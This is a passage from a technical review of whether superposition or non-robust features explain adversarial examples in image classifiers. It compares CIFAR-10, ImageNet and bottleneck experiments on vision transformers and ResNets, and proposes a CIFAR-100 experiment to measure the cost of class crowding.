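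Superposition can explain the first result, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples are just accidents of one network. In the earlier network, four classes share a plane, and classes 2 and 4 point in opposite directions. Attacks towards class 2 change the inputs in different directions depending on the starting class. Averaged over the three starting classes, the changes to inputs 1 and 3 cancel, leaving a rise in input 2 and an equal fall in input 4. A new network trained on such examples could correctly learn that input 2 indicates class 2. Gorton and Lewis make the same argument in general terms, and this small example shows that it can work. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between non-robust features and superposition.

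Other tests should separate them better:

| Test | If superposition is the cause | If non-robust features are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the layers and keep the same training data | Robust accuracy rises as features get more room | Little change, because the brittle patterns still predict the class |
| Examine what an attack adds to the image | Many patterns have nothing to do with the target class | The patterns predict the target class in real images |
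| Compare networks with the same data but different feature arrangements | Few attacks transfer | Many attacks transfer |
| Remove brittle patterns from the data and train normally | Little gain, unless the features also become less crowded | Robust accuracy rises |

The second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a version of the last test and favours their account, but removing patterns from the data also leaves fewer features to store, so superposition could explain the result too. The artificial classifier favours superposition, because attacks on it use inputs unrelated to the target class and transfer poorly between models that arrange their features differently. However, its inputs were designed to contain no non-robust features, so it cannot show which cause matters more in photographs.

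The evidence on layer width is less direct. If narrow layers are more crowded with features, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy, but tests in 2022 found the opposite. This is probably the most serious objection to superposition as a general explanation. It isn't decisive, because a deep network can spread its features over more layers, so each layer may not be especially crowded.

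The two causes may also be hard to separate in practice. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attack on whiskers would then look both like interference with "cat" inside the network and like a brittle pattern in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the brittle patterns are useful at all, arguing that really useful features should also help a model learn good general representations.

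Some adversarial examples seem to involve neither cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. Preetum Nakkiran made such examples in 2019 by searching for perturbations that fooled one network but not identically trained copies of it. They hardly transferred to other networks. Such bugs are probably not typical, since he had to search for them specifically.

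### Three measures of compression

The studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than their titles and abstracts suggest. The table applies three of the measures to a layer with two dimensions, assuming that a sparse autoencoder recovers the features correctly.

| Features in the layer | Features per dimension | Effective features per neuron (ψ) | Singular values of the weights |
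|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular, equally active | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Three at 120°, equally active | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.22 and 1.22 |
| Two perpendicular, one with a vector twice as long | 2.5 | 0.94 | 2 and 1 |
| Two perpendicular, one with 1% of the total activation | 1 | 0.53 | 1 and 1 |

Only the three features at 120° are in superposition, and both feature measures detect it. But that layer's weights are not compressible, because its singular values are equal. The layer with one long vector has no superposition, yet it scores highest on features per dimension and has the most compressible weights. So whether Barsbey and colleagues are right about compressible weights does not determine whether superposition affects robustness.

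The one direct conflict is over adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis find reduces superposition and Bereska and colleagues find can increase it. The difference in tasks may explain this. ImageNet is much harder for a ResNet-18 than CIFAR-10, so by Bereska and colleagues' rule the network's effective features should fall. Measuring both reconstruction error and $F$ on the same networks would show whether the results conflict. A fall in effective features would not settle the cause, because a network that stops using non-robust features should also need fewer features.

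For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the best available evidence concerns compressible weights. A direct test of superposition could use the same setup to train transformers of several widths to the same clean accuracy, keeping the largest singular values of their layers roughly equal, and then compare their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at budgets below 2/255. If the wider networks were still more robust, amplification by the weights could not explain it, and the case for superposition would be much stronger.

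## Judging how far the CIFAR-10 results generalise

Undefended networks of both kinds fail almost completely at the usual perturbation budgets on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10, so this result does not depend on the dataset. The architecture rankings and the evidence for superposition generalise much less well.

### More classes and other images

In 2026, Stevinson and colleagues repeated their bottleneck experiment on three more datasets. Two of these are STL-10, which has ten classes of larger images, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table gives the correlation between the attack profiles, which measures how well an attack's shape in the image matches its shape in the bottleneck.

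| Dataset | Original image size | Classes | Tightest bottleneck | No compression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| STL-10 | 96×96 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Compression raises the correlation on all four datasets. Image size seems to matter little, since the results on STL-10 are much like those on CIFAR-10, even though STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels. (The STL-10 network was a ResNet-50 according to an appendix, but the caption of the results table describes vision transformers.) The number of classes seems to matter far more, since on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have more classes, compression raises the correlation by at most about a third as much as on CIFAR-10.

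Part of the narrowing comes from the uncompressed networks, whose correlation is about twice as high with 100 or 200 classes as with ten. The number of dimensions cannot explain this, because the same calculation that gave a random baseline of 0.07 in ten dimensions gives one below 0.01 in 100. Forced superposition cannot explain it either, because these networks have room for every class. On the larger tasks, more than half of the correlation at the tightest bottleneck is therefore present without forced compression.

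One possible cause is that the scores of rival classes are closer together when there are many classes. A smaller change to the input then fools the network, and the network is closer to linear over that shorter distance, which makes the profiles agree. Another possibility, more favourable to the superposition account, is that a network may crowd similar classes together even when it has room to separate them. Measuring the effective dimension of the uncompressed layer would help to distinguish these explanations.

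Where compression is tightest, comparing datasets at the same ratio of classes to dimensions would help. CIFAR-100 in 20 dimensions and CIFAR-10 in two both have five classes per dimension. Their correlations should be similar if crowding determines the correlation, but CIFAR-100's should be much lower if the number of dimensions does, because the random baseline is 0.03 in 20 dimensions and 0.41 in two.

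A layer that packs many classes too tightly also stops classifying them accurately. In the artificial classifier with two dimensions and the sparsest inputs, accuracy fell from 95% with ten classes to 76% with 20 and 45% with 30. A result from a severely compressed network with 200 classes may therefore reflect the network's poor accuracy more than the crowding of its classes.

### Other architectures

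The 2025 version includes the same bottleneck test on a ResNet-18. Stevinson and colleagues report that, as with the transformer, normalised robust accuracy fell with compression and attacks transferred more often. The ResNet's robust accuracy fell slightly faster than the transformer's as the budget grew. They give no figures for these trends. They report clean accuracies of 92% for the ResNet and 89% for the transformer, although the main text gives 81% for the transformer.

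This makes it unlikely that the 2025 result depends on attention. But the ResNet's decline needs the same checks as the transformer's, because compression also lowers clean accuracy, and the transformer's decline did not reappear in the 2026 figures.

The 2026 version extends the bottleneck experiment to a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which exchanges information between patches through MLPs instead of attention. These tests provide less evidence of generality than they might seem to, because the chain rule should produce some agreement between the two attack profiles in any differentiable network. A better test would be to compare how much compression lowers robust accuracy in each architecture, at equal clean accuracy.

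### Pretrained transformers

Small transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the ten classes similarly across random seeds, and Stevinson and colleagues used this similarity to explain why attacks transfer. They then fine-tuned a ViT-Base pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images, with the same kind of bottleneck added, and the shared arrangement disappeared. The classes were about equally spaced, and their order changed from one run to the next.

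Stevinson and colleagues attribute the arrangement of the classes to the network's errors. A transformer with 81% accuracy confuses cats with dogs, so it places them side by side, and a transformer trained from another seed does the same because it confuses the same pairs. The pretrained transformer makes almost no errors, so they don't favour one arrangement over another. Stevinson and colleagues connect this to neural collapse, a tendency of well-trained classifiers to gather each class around a single point and spread those points evenly.

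Ten classes can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, so two pretrained networks with two-dimensional bottlenecks will almost never share an order. If the superposition account is right, attacks should transfer between them less often than between the weaker networks, but the 2025 version does not report whether they do. This omission matters because people usually fine-tune a pretrained transformer instead of training one on CIFAR-10 alone.

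Without a bottleneck, however, accurate pretrained networks should all arrange the ten classes in the same way, because ten equally spaced classes have only one possible arrangement in nine or more dimensions, apart from rotations and reflections. Yet in Mahmood and colleagues' tests of such networks, attacks transferred almost perfectly between two copies of ViT-B/16 but much less often from the larger BiT model to ViT-B/16. If all these networks space their classes evenly, the class arrangement cannot explain the difference in transfer. Features in earlier layers might explain it, but a bottleneck at the output does not measure them.

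The pretrained transformer could still provide a cleaner test of robustness than the one trained from scratch. If its clean accuracy stays near 100% even with a two-dimensional bottleneck, lower clean accuracy cannot explain any fall in robust accuracy. Running AutoAttack on it at several small perturbation budgets and bottleneck widths would take little additional training.

### Larger images and the ImageNet ranking

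Rankings of defended networks also change between datasets. Wu and colleagues observed in 2025 that WideResNets led RobustBench on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while transformers led on ImageNet. They took this as a sign that transformers overtake WideResNets given enough data.

However, the ImageNet ranking does not show that attention beats convolution, because modern convolutional networks remained competitive even though the older WideResNet design lost its lead. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the 24 models that RobustBench ranked highest on ImageNet at 4/255 in February 2025 included the transformers Swin-L and Swin-B and the convolutional networks ConvNeXt-L and ConvNeXt-B. Three more of the 24 were built on the weights of Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L.

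More training data is a plausible reason for the change, since ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images, the transformer matched or slightly outperformed the WideResNet, which fits this explanation.

Compute may be another reason. WRN-70-16 needs 38.81 billion operations for a 32×32 image. Applying the same layers to a 224×224 image without shrinking it first would take 49 times as many, or about 1.9 trillion. A transformer can avoid this increase by using larger patches. ViT-B/2 cuts a CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches and ViT-B/16 cuts an ImageNet image into 196, so the two need similar amounts of compute. A leaderboard can rank only the networks that someone had enough compute to train, which makes the largest WideResNets poor candidates at this image size.

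Results from Mo and colleagues show a reversal even among transformers. They trained the same two designs on both datasets, with and without their two warm-up methods:

| Accuracy under AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, no warm-up | 49.06% | 28.81% |
| ViT-B, both warm-ups | 50.03% | 34.62% |
| Swin-B, no warm-up | 46.89% | 37.91% |
| Swin-B, both warm-ups | 47.50% | 38.61% |

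ViT-B is ahead by 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 but behind by 4 to 9 points on ImageNet. The warm-ups help ViT-B six times as much on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Mo and colleagues trained for only ten epochs on ImageNet, which may have been too few for ViT-B. Its clean accuracy there was 62.34% without the warm-ups and 69.10% with them.

Training can also affect robustness more than architecture does. In 2022, Mo and colleagues' best Swin-B reached 38.61% robust accuracy. In the same year, Debenedetti and colleagues cited a Swin-B from the EasyRobust library that reached 47.42%, almost the same as their own XCiT-L12 at 47.60%. Their XCiT-L12 had scored 43.78% before they retrained it with two-step attacks. These differences of 4 to 9 points between versions of the same design are larger than most gaps that researchers attribute to attention or convolution.

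CIFAR-10 is useful for finding out whether a method works at all, but a lead of one or two points on it is weak evidence of which network would do better on ImageNet.

### Ten classes and thousands of unlabelled features

A bottleneck at the output tests one kind of crowding, in which ten known classes share a few dimensions. Inside a large network, a layer may hold thousands of unlabelled features, such as textures, parts of objects or types of lighting. Sparse autoencoders can only estimate these features. Bereska and colleagues cite work that extracted millions of features from one large language model.

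The two kinds of crowding differ in form. When ten class vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81. In a 768-dimensional ViT-Base layer, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 in size. Each overlap is then weak, but there may be very many of them. If the layer held 10,000 features in random directions, and an attacker could change each one freely, the overlaps would let a change of fixed length move the reading of one feature by

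$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{9{,}999}{768}} \approx 3.7$$

times as much as it could without them. For the ten classes around the circle, the same calculation gives $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$. Large layers could therefore be more exposed than the bottleneck. They could also be less exposed, because an attacker who controls 3,072 colour values cannot set 10,000 features independently, and later layers may filter out weak interference. The bottleneck experiment cannot settle which effect is stronger.

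Features in a large network also occur together in more complicated ways than classes do. An image has one class label but may contain fur, whiskers and a sofa. In the artificial classifier, such correlations influence the arrangement less as the network grows. When Stevinson and colleagues correlated pairs of classes, the similarity between separately trained networks was 0.47 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions but only 0.25 with 90 classes in 30. Independent data gave about 0.17 in both cases. Only the strongest correlations, with the classes arranged in a ring, still produced a similarity of 0.80 at the larger size.

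Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to persist in larger models because the number of features worth representing also grows with model size. They cite evidence that larger models need larger sparse autoencoders. This is a good reason to think that large networks have superposition, but a network can have both superposition and adversarial examples without the first causing the second.

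Their only test on a large vision model is preliminary. It uses a vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They tested images that the transformer classified correctly, replacing the activations of one layer at a time with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, about 5/255.

| Accuracy after reconstruction | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
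|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked images | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Images with random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

Without reconstruction, accuracy was 100% on the original images, 0% on the attacked ones and 98% on the noisy ones. The attack therefore remains almost as effective after reconstruction, so the autoencoder's features must capture most of the harmful change. Researchers can thus study an attack feature by feature. Stevinson and colleagues then compared how many features are active, and which ones, in attacked and noisy images. The noise is a useful control that Gorton and Lewis's feature counts lacked.

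These comparisons still do not test interference. To test it, researchers would have to show that an attack mostly changes features whose directions overlap with those that decide the class, and changes them more than equally active features that do not overlap. They could then remove the overlapping part of each change and see whether the attack still works.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

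A decisive experiment has to vary crowding without varying the images, the number of dimensions or the quality of the classifier. CIFAR-100 allows this. An experimenter can divide its 100 classes at random into 20 groups of five, then train one set of networks to name the class and another to name only the group, using the same images. Both sets must learn to recognise much the same objects, because the classes in a random group have little in common.

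Each network would have a linear bottleneck of either 20 or 128 dimensions, and the whole network would be trained from scratch. Twenty dimensions are enough for the 20 groups but force superposition of the 100 classes, while 128 are enough for both. Every network would be judged only on whether it predicts the correct group. For networks that predict classes, a group's score would be the highest score among its five classes. An attack would succeed only if it changed the predicted group, so the attacker would always have 19 wrong answers to aim for.

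Let $R(k, m)$ be the robust accuracy of networks with $k$ labels and $m$ dimensions. The cost of crowding is

$$S = \big[R(100,128) - R(100,20)\big] - \big[R(20,128) - R(20,20)\big].$$

The first bracket is the accuracy that a network with 100 labels loses when the layer is narrow, and the second is the same loss for a network with 20 labels. Subtracting removes the ordinary effect of a narrower layer and any benefit that more detailed labels bring at both widths. If superposition makes these networks vulnerable, $S$ should be clearly positive.

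The experiment should cross these four conditions with two architectures, such as a vision transformer and a ResNet of similar size, and with both ordinary and adversarial training. Both kinds of training are needed because the effects of training can depend on the architecture. *RobustART* (2021) reports that mild adversarial training, with a budget of 0.5/255, raised the clean accuracy of transformers and MLP-Mixers but lowered that of convolutional networks.

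The networks being compared should also have matching clean accuracy. Saving each network at many points during training would let researchers compare robust accuracy at the same clean group accuracy. They should also report results for the fully trained networks, since stopping early can itself affect robustness.

AutoAttack should alter the original pixels, at budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2/255 for models with ordinary training and 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 for those with adversarial training. The two groups could then be compared at the shared budgets of 1 and 2/255. An additional attack that targets attention would help guard against overestimating the transformers' robustness.

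Training each of the 16 combinations with five random seeds gives 80 networks. If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the standard error of $S$ is $\sqrt{4/5} \approx 0.9$ points, which is small enough to detect an effect of about 2 points. If an ordinary run takes two GPU-hours and a ten-step adversarial run takes 22, training all the networks takes about 960 GPU-hours, excluding the attacks used for evaluation.

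If $S$ were near zero in all four pairings of architecture and training, that would rule out class crowding as a major cause of vulnerability in these networks. If $S$ were positive in only one architecture, that would suggest the effect depends on how that architecture uses the crowded layer. If $S$ were positive in all four pairings, the next step would be to measure the largest singular values of the trained layers to check whether the crowded networks simply amplify every change more.

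Placing the narrow layer halfway through the network would bring the same design closer to testing unlabelled features, because the layer would have to carry whatever the later layers need, not just the classes. The number of labels would then control the crowding less directly, so a sparse autoencoder would be needed to confirm that the networks with 100 labels hold more features in that layer.
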